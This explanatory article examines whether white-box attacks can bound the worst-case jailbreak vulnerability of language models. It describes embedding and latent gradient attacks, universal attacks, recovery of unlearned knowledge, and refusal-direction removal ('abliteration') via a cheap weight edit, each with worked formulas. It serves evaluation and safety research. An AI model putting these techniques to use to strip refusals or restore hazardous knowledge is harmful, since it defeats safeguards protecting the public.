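# Using white-box elicitation to bound the worst-case jailbreak vulnerability of language models

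## Jailbreaks, access to a model's internals, and what a bound would be

A large language model is a program that continues text, and companies that offer one to the public usually train it to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive material. Users can often get round the refusal by rewording the request. A wording that works is called a jailbreak, and developers search for jailbreaks before release to judge how much harm a model could do if misused. Failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, because another tester may still succeed. White-box elicitation is meant to address this problem. A tester with access to the model's internals changes the numbers inside it until harmful behaviour appears, then infers from the result the worst behaviour that any wording could have drawn out of the original model. Researchers disagree about whether this inference is valid, and in what form.

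### From text to numbers and back

These models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains step by step how they work. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A table called the embedding matrix has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This row is the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). In each layer, an attention block gathers information from earlier positions in the text, and then a feed-forward block processes each position separately.

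Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that at every token position

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. It may be a few hundred numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. An activation is a vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, another matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The program draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text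 and repeats the process. At ordinary settings the draw is random, so the model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on another.

The weights are the numbers in all these matrices, often billions of them. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. A user's prompt determines the tokens, the tokens determine the embeddings, and the embeddings and weights together determine the activations. Someone who can only type prompts can therefore influence the activations only through the choice of tokens.

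### Safety training, jailbreaks and access

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, after which it will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Safety training then teaches it to refuse or avoid harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of producing one. Some wrap the request in a science-fiction story, some translate it into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and others use a computer search to find a string of odd tokens to append to it. All eight are prompt attacks, also called input-space attacks, which search for jailbreaks by changing only the text given to the model.

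Training a model to refuse requests leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, therefore argue for unlearning, which is training meant to remove a capability or body of knowledge, not just the willingness to use it. If unlearning works, a jailbreak achieves little because the dangerous knowledge is gone. The worst-case question is therefore how compliant any prompt could make a model with safety training, or how much of the knowledge any prompt could bring back in a model that has undergone unlearning.

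The methods a tester can try depend on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access using terms from software testing. Black-box access means only being able to send text to a model and read its replies. White-box access means being able to read and change the model's embeddings, activations, gradients and weights. (A gradient lists, for each number in some part of the model, how a small change to that number would alter the output, and a program can use it to move the output towards a chosen target.) Grey-box access lies in between, such as when a provider reveals the probabilities of the next token. The paper also describes an arrangement in which auditors can run any computation on a model but cannot copy its weights, so white-box testing is possible for closed models if the developer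 agrees. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model without needing such agreement.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) use "model tampering" to mean changes to a model's activations or weights, rather than its input text. Here the term also covers changes to the embeddings. An embedding attack uses gradients to search for input vectors that elicit harmful output, and these vectors need not correspond to any real token. A latent attack does the same with the activations of an inner layer. Other methods cancel the refusal direction, a direction in activation space that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and drives refusal. Fine-tuning changes the weights by briefly training the model further on chosen examples.

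### Scoring harm

Most papers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer that a judge, usually another language model, scores as harmful. Attacks often make several tries at each request. A common rule, which Nguyen and colleagues write out as a formula, counts the request as broken if the judge scores any of up to K answers as harmful. For instance, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) sent each model 727 different prompts per request in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* and recorded a success if any of them worked.

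An attack's success rate depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety tries give about a 60% chance. Two success rates are therefore comparable only if the attacks behind them were allowed a similar number of tries.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues attacked three models with 50 requests each, using translation into four little-used languages. A keyword judge, which passes any answer that contains no phrase from a list of refusals, counted 144 successes out of 150, or 96.0%. A language model that followed a stricter scoring guide counted 4, or 2.7%. The researchers found the reason when they read the answers. In 31 of the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, the model had only translated the request back into English.

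That stricter guide comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, who wanted a measure of how much an answer would help somebody with bad intentions. Their judge decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. It then rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and computes

StrongREJECT score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

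where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that complies, with a raw 4 for specificity and a raw 2 for convincingness, gets (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. A refusal gets 0, and so does compliant gibberish.

Souly and colleagues checked the score against 1,361 answers that human raters had marked on the same scale. Keyword matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average, nearly half the scale, while the StrongREJECT judge was off by about 0.01. They also found that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so many apparent successes contain nothing useful, which a score based only on the absence of refusal would miss.

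Later work raises more doubts about automated judges in general. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from five attacks on four models, and reports that the judges performed on average only slightly better than chance. The sample contained only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already marked as harmful, so this figure does not give the error rate on ordinary transcripts. But a search for the worst case produces the same kind of sample, because an attack that generates thousands of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score will select for the judge's mistakes as well as the model's failures.

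### Scoring hazardous knowledge

Researchers usually measure the knowledge that remains in a model after unlearning with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark by Li and colleagues. It has 1,273 four-choice questions, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Experts wrote the questions about knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or a precursor to it, and Li and colleagues removed sensitive material so that they could publish the set. One question asks which of several viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells, works in both dividing and non-dividing cells.

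Guessing gives a score of about 25% on the test. The Code World Model assessment gives scores between 78.1% and 86.4% for four open-weight models, none of which had undergone unlearning for the test. Successful unlearning should bring the score close to 25%, and an attack succeeds to the extent that it raises the score again.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with a weapon. A high score shows much less, because making a weapon also takes the ability to combine facts into a long sequence of correct steps. Models can also score well by exploiting the test's format. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that a program which always picks the longest answer scores 46%. They made a subset of 868 questions by dropping every one that three other models could answer from the choices alone. On the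 full set, a rise from 25% to 46% after an attack might therefore reflect only a recovered skill at multiple-choice tests, with no recovered knowledge of biology.

### The worst prompt

With a score in hand, the quantity that everyone would like to know has a short definition. Let P be the set of allowed prompts for some harmful request, and let S(p) be the harm score of the answer that prompt p obtains. The model's worst-case vulnerability on that request is

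V = the maximum of S(p) over all p in P.

For a whole list of requests one can average these maxima.

The definition leaves several choices open, including which prompts to allow in P. Beyer and colleagues point out that some hosted models let the user write the first words of the model's answer, and an evaluator has to decide whether that counts as a prompt. P should also exclude prompts that dictate the harmful answer and ask the model to repeat it, since they would score highly but reveal nothing about the model. Che and colleagues deal with a similar problem in their attacks by requiring the same attack to work across many requests, so the attack can't supply a particular answer.

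Because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary randomly, S(p) could be either the average score over many answers or the highest score in a fixed number of answers, and these can differ widely. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, their strict judge counted no successes in the main test. When they drew 100 answers to each unchanged request, it counted success on half of the requests.

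Once the choices are fixed, V is a definite number, because a model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length and P is therefore finite. Nobody can compute V by trying every prompt, however. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^100 strings of just 20 tokens, and Che and colleagues note that such strings far outnumber the particles in the known universe. Any real search covers a tiny subset T of P, and the highest score in a subset cannot exceed the highest score in the whole:

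the maximum over T ≤ the maximum over P = V.

A prompt search thus gives only a lower bound on V. If it finds a prompt that scores 0.25, then V is at least 0.25, provided that the judge scored that answer correctly. More searching can raise the lower bound, but it can't establish an upper bound below 1, even if a month of searching finds no higher score.

### The containment argument

White-box elicitation appeals to people who want a ceiling because of a simple piece of reasoning about sets. Let Q be a set of internal changes, for instance every way of choosing the input vectors freely. Suppose that for each allowed prompt there is a change in Q with exactly the same effect on the model's answer. Then Q contains everything that prompts can do, and more besides. A maximum over a larger set is at least as high as the maximum over any part of it, so if W is the highest harm score that any change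 in Q can produce,

V ≤ W.

Whoever knew W would have a true upper bound on the harm that any prompt could do.

The supposition holds for some kinds of tampering but not others. It holds for an unrestricted embedding attack, in which the attacker may set as many input vectors as a prompt may have tokens, each to any value. Every prompt enters the model as a sequence of embeddings, so this attacker can reproduce any prompt exactly. It also holds for an attacker who may overwrite the activations of one layer at every position, including the positions of the answer as it is generated, because the later layers receive no other input. Practical attacks are usually narrower. They alter a few positions, keep each change small, or add a single fixed vector everywhere, and some prompts may then have effects that no permitted change can match. For fine-tuning, it seems plausible that some setting of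 the weights would make a model answer the plain request just as the original answers the worst jailbreak, but nothing in the model's construction guarantees that a short fine-tuning run can reach it. Where the supposition fails, W itself may lie below V.

Even where containment holds there is a second gap, and it is the more serious one in practice. Nobody knows W either. A gradient search starts somewhere, takes a limited number of steps and reports the best change it met, which is a lower bound on W for the same reason that a prompt search gives a lower bound on V. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, attacked 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings of each attack on each model. The highest StrongREJECT score exceeded 0.74 for every model. They call this the worst-case score, and it is the worst that they found; a better search might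 have gone higher. (They counted only tampered models that kept at least 90% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a badly damaged model can look compliant while being of no use to anybody.)

The evaluator has found a value F and knows that F ≤ W and V ≤ W. These inequalities don't determine whether F is above or below V.

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose that the worst prompt for some model scores 0.40 and the worst internal change scores 0.90. The evaluator knows neither number. Their prompt search finds a prompt that scores 0.25. They then run two white-box searches for internal changes, one weak and one strong.

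| Quantity | Score | Known to the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt, V | 0.40 | No |
| Best result of the prompt search | 0.25 | Yes |
| Worst internal change, W | 0.90 | No |
| Result of a weak internal search | 0.30 | Yes |
| Result of a strong internal search | 0.85 | Yes |

The weak search returns 0.30, but a prompt that scores 0.40 exists and somebody may find it. An evaluator who took 0.30 as a ceiling would still feel confirmed, because it exceeds the prompt search's result. The strong search returns 0.85, more than twice V. An evaluator who acted on it might hold back a model whose real exposure to prompts was moderate. Both white-box results exceed the known prompt result, so the evaluator cannot tell from that comparison whether a white-box result is below V or far above it.

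The strong search also shows that a number can be above V without being useful. On a scale that ends at 1, for example, 1 is an upper bound for every model. A useful bound must also be close to V, but the freedom that helps Q contain all prompts also lets it contain changes unrelated to any prompt, which can push the bound far above V.

### Three claims and four views

Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from asking one number to support claims of different strength.

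The strongest claim is an upper bound, a value that the harm obtainable with any allowed prompt provably cannot exceed. Establishing one this way requires proving containment and then proving that no change in Q scores higher than the stated value. Gradient search proves neither. Attempts to prove such limits mathematically are a separate line of work called certification.

A cautious estimate is weaker than a bound, because it is a value that exceeded the success of prompt attacks in the cases tested, without proof that it always will. The evidence for it is only as good as the prompt attacks used in those cases. In the example above, the weak search would count as a success because 0.30 is higher than 0.25.

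A predictor is a white-box score that rises and falls with the success rate of prompt attacks across models, so an evaluator can use it to forecast that rate or to rank models. Unlike an upper bound, it can be lower than the success rate. For example, a score that always equaled half the success rate would predict it perfectly but would not be an upper bound. Assigning every model a score of 1 would give a valid upper bound, because success rates cannot exceed 1, but it would not help predict which models are more vulnerable.

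Researchers have taken four views of white-box results. Che and colleagues hold that tampering can give a cautious estimate by testing a model under more stress than it will face in use, and they report that fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that white-box success does not reveal weakness to prompts, because pushing a model's activations along a chosen direction almost surely puts it in a state that no text could produce. Beyer and colleagues use tests that need little compute, including an embedding attack, to predict and rank the results of compute-heavy prompt attacks, but not to bound them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, set refusal aside and measured what OpenAI's open-weight model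 gpt-oss could do after they fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

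## Searching embeddings and activations by gradient descent

All four views depend on measurements that testers get by changing a model's internals, so it matters how testers choose the changes. In embedding attacks and latent attacks, they leave the weights unchanged and use gradient descent to find the vectors they use.

### The embedding attack

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre et al., 2023) proposed embedding attacks as a threat to open-weight chat models, and *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre et al., 2024) tested them at length. In the 2024 version, the attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends n vectors that can take any values.

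Gradient descent needs a target that is measurable at every step, and "a harmful answer" is too vague for that. The attacker therefore picks an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is a guide", and searches for vectors that make the model likely to begin that way, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

Call the embeddings of the request r, the free vectors a, and the tokens of the opening y₁ to yₘ. The loss is

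L(a) = − the sum over j of log P(yⱼ | r, a, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁),

which is low when the model gives the whole opening a high probability. At each step the program runs the model forwards to compute the loss, then backwards to compute the gradient, and applies

new a = a − α × sign(gradient of L at a).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every number in every free vector moves up or down by the same small amount α. (The 2023 paper prints a plus sign in this rule, which would make the loss rise; the 2024 paper has the minus.)

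Take an invented case with a single free vector of two numbers, currently (1, 2). Suppose that the model opens affirmatively with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

z = 3 × first number − 4 × second number + 3.

At the start, z is −2, so p is 0.12 and the loss, −ln p, is 2.13. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) × (3, −4), or about (−2.64, 3.52), so the loss falls if the first number rises or the second falls. With α = 0.1, the update moves the vector to (1.1, 1.9). Now z is −1.3, p is 0.21 and the loss is 1.54. A real attack repeats this step on vectors with thousands of numbers each.

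In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues got Llama 2 7B Chat to begin its response to every request in their test set with an affirmative phrase, using 8.8 forward and backward passes on average. Without the sign function, they needed about ten times as many. They noticed, however, that the model sometimes got stuck repeating the phrase instead of answering the request.

### Why free vectors are easier to search than tokens

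There may be no token with the embedding (1.1, 1.9), so an attacker who can only type text may be unable to take the step in the example. They would have to switch to another token, and the gradient at the current vector is poor at predicting the effect of such a large change. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known prompt attack that searches for a string of odd tokens to append to a request, uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on many candidates to find which ones help. The embedding attack can move all its vectors at once, in a small step that usually has the effect the gradient predicts.

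A free vector also carries far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 supplies about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) reports that changing the activations at one token position can dictate up to about 100 tokens of output exactly. It also reports that a bit of input controls a similar amount of output whether the attacker supplies it through tokens or through activations. This suggests that attacks on vectors are stronger mainly because the attacker controls more bits.

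The same freedom makes success harder to interpret. An attacker who can dictate 100 tokens can make a model output text that no prompt would have produced and that may contain information the model never learned.

### Attacks on single requests

In the 2024 paper, Schwinn and colleagues fitted separate vectors to each request from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They report that the attack succeeded on 100% of requests for each of five open models: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, and two models trained with circuit breaking, a defence that had withstood earlier attacks. It also succeeded on every request for Llama 3 70B, a much larger model. None of the automated prompt attacks in the comparison reached 100% on every model.

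The reported success rate is higher because the researchers checked the model's answer at 20 points during each search and counted a success if any of the 20 was harmful. An earlier version of the paper, which tested Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard, shows how much this can matter. On Llama 2, the success rate was 68.5% when they judged only the first answer with the target opening, and 100% when any attempt counted. The evaluation in the final version also had the model continue from the affirmative opening, so the free vectors did not have to produce the opening unaided. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct.

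In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran the 2024 attack on four small models. They let each model write its whole answer and counted an answer as harmful only if two language-model judges agreed. The attack succeeded on 18% to 49% of 520 AdvBench requests, depending on the model. The highest rate was on Llama 2 7B Chat, for which the original paper reported 100%. On Llama 3.2, 83% of answers avoided every phrase on a list of refusals but the judges found only 18% harmful, so lowering the loss often removed the refusal without producing harmful content.

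Their own method adjusts the embeddings of the request itself instead of adding vectors after it. If the first search fails, the method restarts from the original embeddings with a different target, up to four times. According to the same two judges, it succeeded on 72% to 79% of the AdvBench requests and 38% to 50% of 320 HarmBench requests. The 2024 attack succeeded on 17% to 39% of those HarmBench requests.

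Li, Fung and colleagues credit the gain partly to editing the request in place, but their data do not show how much came from the editing and how much from the extra attempts. They report round-by-round results only for the refusal-phrase measure. By that measure, their first round alone did worse than the 2024 attack on three of the four models on AdvBench (22% against 41% on Llama 2). The later rounds added 19 to 38 percentage points, so repeated searching clearly helped.

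*JailBound* (2026) combines the two designs, using both a free prefix and an editable block of the prompt's own embeddings. It also directs part of its search to the region where the model switches between safe and unsafe answers. These improvements show evaluators that the older attack missed successful jailbreaks, and that its results substantially understated the worst that free vectors could do to those models.

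### One request or many

An attacker can also fit a single set of vectors to many requests by minimising the average loss over them, which Schwinn and colleagues call a universal attack. They fitted one to half of the HarmBench requests and tested it on the other half. It succeeded on 91.6% of the unseen requests for Llama 2 7B Chat, and on 97.5% and 96.25% for the circuit-breaker versions of Mistral and Llama 3. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 steps reached 88.8% on the same kind of test, and the universal attack matched that after 9 steps.

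This kind of transfer is evidence that the attack has switched off something general rather than just supplied a particular answer. That is why Che and colleagues also made their attacks universal.

Universal attacks have less freedom, however. If Sᵢ(a) is the harm score that the free vectors a obtain on request i, then

the maximum over a of the average of Sᵢ(a) ≤ the average over i of the maximum over a of Sᵢ(a).

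On the left side, one set of vectors is optimized across all requests, while on the right side the vectors are optimized separately for each request. A real user can tailor a prompt to a single request, so even the best universal attack may be less effective than tailored prompts.

The unlearning experiments in the 2024 paper turn this inequality into a test of the search itself. Schwinn and colleagues wrote 55 questions about the Harry Potter novels and put them to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the books. The original Llama 2 answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned model 3.6%. Embedding attacks, whose target openings did not contain the answers, brought some of the knowledge back:

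| Number of free vectors | Fitted to each question | Fitted to all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 30.9% |
| 5 | 21.8% | 30.9% |
| 20 | 20.0% | 25.5% |

The per-question attacker could have copied the universal vectors and scored at least as well as the universal attacker. It scored lower in every row, so the result of its white-box search, F, must have been below W, the worst that the permitted changes could do. The search fell short because gradient descent minimised the loss on an opening instead of maximising the score of the answer. The per-question attacker's success also fell as it gained more vectors. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because large changes make the opening very likely but garble the text that follows.

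Comparing the recovery with the original model's 34.5% overstates it, because that figure comes from one try per question, while the attack had many tries and could also take answers from the model's intermediate layers. With the final layer alone, the best result in the earlier version was 25.5%, lower than the 27.8% from sampling 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model with no attack. The experiment shows that the training left much of the knowledge in place, but it gives little sign that free vectors recovered more of it than repeated sampling could.

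A second unlearning test, TOFU, uses facts about invented authors, which a model can learn only by being trained on them. With two unlearning methods, the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.28 and 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Embedding attacks raised it to between 0.49 and 0.54.

### The latent attack

The same search can work further inside the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat a model as two functions in sequence. The first, f, turns the text x into activations at some inner layer, and the second, g, turns those activations into output probabilities. The attacker adds a perturbation δ between them and solves

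minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y) over δ, with the length of δ at most ε,

where y is the harmful completion that the attacker wants. The length is the ordinary one, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, also known as the L2 norm. Sheshadri and colleagues built the attack for use in safety training, where the model learns to behave well in spite of it.

They keep δ within the limit by projected gradient descent. After each step the program measures δ, and if it is longer than ε, shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction. Suppose that the two numbers in the earlier example, (1, 2), are now an activation, and that the same formula gives the probability of an affirmative opening. This time the attacker follows the gradient itself and not just its sign. A step of size 0.25 gives

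δ = −0.25 × (−2.64, 3.52) = (0.66, −0.88),

which has length 1.10. Left alone, it would raise p from 0.12 to 0.97. If ε is 0.5, projection shrinks it to (0.30, −0.40). The activation becomes (1.3, 1.6) and p is 0.62.

The result thus depends largely on the limit, and the theory of language models gives no way to choose it. The attack fails on models with real weaknesses if the limit is too tight, while a loose limit can let the perturbation overwhelm the request or reduce the output to nonsense. Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by trying several values. They perturbed only the prompt's token positions, usually at four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit, because this worked better than perturbing a single layer.

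Che and colleagues used a simpler version for the comparison with prompt attacks described earlier. Their latent attack changes layer 5 activations at the positions of a short introduction to every question. They put a norm limit on their embedding attack too, although the original attack had none. Methods called "embedding attacks" in different papers can therefore search quite different sets of changes.

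Other versions do not restrict the perturbation to the prompt. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) perturbs one layer at a chosen step as the model writes its answer, and rescales the perturbation to resemble the model's normal activations so that the text is less likely to become incoherent. It repeats the test layer by layer to find which layers are most sensitive. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) also intervenes in the residual stream. It uses a compliant continuation to guide the search but judges success on the model's complete answer, which avoids counting a reply as harmful just because it starts compliantly.

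### Which searches contain every prompt

Unconstrained free vectors at the n positions an attacker controls can reproduce any string of n tokens but not a longer prompt, so the containment argument holds only for prompts of up to n tokens. It also doesn't cover later turns of a conversation, in which a user can build on the model's earlier replies.

The 2024 attack covers less than this because it keeps the request fixed and adds the free vectors after it. Its search space includes the request followed by any n tokens, but not translations of the request, rewordings, or stories wrapped around it. In the Harry Potter tests, n was at most 20, while a role-play prompt can run to hundreds of tokens. Free vectors may well be more powerful than such a prompt in practice, but that would be an observation about particular models and wouldn't follow from containment.

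A norm limit removes the guarantee. In the small example, the best perturbation of length 0.5 gives p = 0.62. Suppose a rewording of the request would produce the activation (2, 1), which gives z = 5 and p = 0.99. The rewording moves the activation by 1.41, almost three times the limit, so even a latent attack that searches the whole permitted region would give a value of p well below what a prompt achieves.

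Where a search ends matters as well as where it is allowed to go. Li, Fung and colleagues let the search change every embedding in the request but penalise large changes. The vectors they find lie so close to the originals that rounding each one to the nearest token gives back the request unchanged. The only text near those vectors is therefore the plain request, which the model usually refuses. Mishra and colleagues argue that someone who can only type may not be able to exploit a weakness of this kind.

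Some recent papers nevertheless treat the result of an embedding search as a ceiling. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) introduces its search as a way of "strictly upper-bounding" what an attacker can do. The paper compares the search with PEZ, a prompt attack that also adjusts continuous vectors but rounds them to real tokens before every run of the model. Both attacks were tested on Gemma 2 9B as released and after each of four kinds of further training, including the paper's own methods, LIRA and AdLIRA. These two methods train a model to represent a harmful instruction as if it were harmless.

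| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Embedding attack | PEZ |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 95.3% | 57.1% |
| Gradient difference | 93.9% | 44.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% |

The embedding attack did better than PEZ on all five, as expected of a search without the rounding step. But PEZ is a fairly weak baseline, since *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) reports that it underperformed as a jailbreak method. The 49.2% also comes from a single search, so a better search or a prompt of a different shape might exceed it. Still, the table shows that embedding attacks don't always succeed, so they can distinguish between at least some defences.

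*Steerable by Design* (2026) makes a similar claim about free vectors used against a different target. The paper trains models to express a chosen concept in their text and measures how much of the concept survives an attack. Two conventionally trained models kept 73% to 85% of it under text attacks, but only 33% to 42% under free input vectors. The paper's own model kept 81% under free input vectors, but lost most of the concept when the attacker could also write vectors into 14 of its layers. A model's white-box robustness therefore depends on which vectors the attacker can set.

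### Computing cost

Even an evaluator who wants no ceiling may prefer these searches because they are fast. Che and colleagues counted how many times each of their attacks ran the model forwards and backwards:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack | 600 | 600 |
| Latent attack | 600 | 600 |
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
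| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |

The last four are prompt attacks. AutoPrompt and GCG use gradients to choose tokens, PAIR has a second language model write and revise the prompt, and BEAST builds a string one token at a time from tokens to which the target model assigns high probability. Che and colleagues conclude that tampering was more efficient, but they warn that passes over texts of different lengths take different amounts of compute.

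That conclusion fits GCG and AutoPrompt better than the other two. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so 600 forward and 600 backward passes are equivalent to about 1,800 forward passes. This is nearly three times BEAST's total and close to PAIR's, excluding the computation used by PAIR's second model.

The embedding attack has a clearer advantage in speed. Schwinn and colleagues report that it takes 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, depending on the model, while every prompt attack they timed averages more than 200 seconds. Beyer and colleagues measured about 5 seconds per request on one Nvidia H100 processor, compared with 1,731 seconds for their full set of six prompt attacks. For their 300 requests, that is 25 minutes of computing per model instead of six days. Sending the same requests without an attack takes about five minutes. In those six days, however,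 the prompt attacks produce 727 different prompts per request, and each one that succeeds is a jailbreak that somebody could type.

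## Removing the refusal direction from a model's activations

Embedding and latent attacks use gradients to search for a change that makes the model comply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to switch off refusal with less compute. It needs only a list of harmful requests and a list of harmless ones, without gradients or examples of harmful answers. Many later white-box tests build on this method and can share its weaknesses.

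### Finding and removing the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the token positions just after the instruction. (Chat software wraps each instruction in a fixed template, and the model's answer begins right after the template's last tokens.) For one layer and position, let μ be the average activation over the harmful instructions and ν the average over the harmless ones. The candidate refusal direction is

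r = μ − ν,

and u = r / |r| is the same vector scaled to length 1.

Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate direction. The researchers tested every candidate on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions. They considered only candidates that made the model refuse harmless requests when added and barely changed its next-token probabilities on those requests when removed. From these, they chose the one whose removal reduced refusal most. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might only stop the model from writing particular words such as "I cannot".

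The edit then subtracts from every activation x, at every layer and token position, its component along u:

x′ = x − (u · x) u.

For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce (4, 1) and (6, −1), which average to (5, 0). Two harmless ones produce (1, −3) and (3, −5), which average to (2, −4). Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and u is (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful request produces the activation (7, 1), whose component along u is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. Subtracting 5u, or (3, 4), leaves (4, −3), whose component along u is zero.

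The same edit can go into the weights because the residual stream is a sum, and a matrix W produces each of its terms. If no term has a component along u, the sum cannot have one either. Arditi and colleagues therefore replace each such matrix with

W′ = W − u uᵀ W,

and treat any added constants in the same way. The edited model computes exactly what the original would compute with the subtraction applied as it runs, and anyone can use it without special software. By their estimate, editing a model with 70 billion weights costs less than $5 of computing. Practitioners call the weight edit "abliteration".

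### Results on refusal

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before the edit and far fewer after it. Adding r at a single layer instead made models refuse harmless requests, such as one to list the health benefits of yoga.

They also compared the edit with prompt attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench. The results depended heavily on the system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's message.

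| Model | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt | GCG, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% | – |

With the default system prompt, the prompt attack GCG succeeded more often than the white-box edit on all three Llama 2 models. The edit succeeded 4.4% of the time on the largest model, and an evaluator who took that as a cautious estimate would have been too low by a factor of eight. The containment argument does not apply to a single fixed edit like this one. The edit succeeded more often without the system prompt. Someone with the weights can leave the prompt out, but a user of a hosted model usually can't, so those higher rates don't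 apply to most hosted use.

The edit did little damage to the models' abilities. For 11 of the 13, scores on general tests stayed within the original model's 99% confidence interval, except for a small, consistent drop on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions.

Arditi and colleagues appended an adversarial suffix, a string of odd tokens found by search, to 128 harmful requests for the smallest Qwen model. The suffix lowered the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. At least one prompt-based jailbreak therefore reduces the same component of the activations that the edit removes, though the evidence comes from one suffix and one model. They call their method of extracting the direction "likely not optimal" and present the work as proof that such a direction exists.

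### Moving past the decision boundary

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*, explain why removal often falls short. They treat the direction as a linear classifier, which gives each activation the score

φ(x) = w · x + b

and predicts refusal if the score is positive and compliance if it is negative. The activations that score exactly zero form a flat boundary. With w = u and b = 0, the score is u · x, which is the component that removal subtracts. Removal therefore moves the activation to the boundary by the shortest path and stops there. Any smaller change would leave it on the refusal side, so this is the weakest change that stops the classifier from predicting refusal.

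In the example, the harmful activation (7, 1) has a score of 5. If the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−φ)) converts scores into probabilities, the classifier predicts a 99.3% probability of refusal. Removing the refusal direction lowers the score to 0 and the probability to 50%. The average harmless activation, (2, −4), has a score of −2, so the edited activation has not reached the region where harmless requests usually lie.

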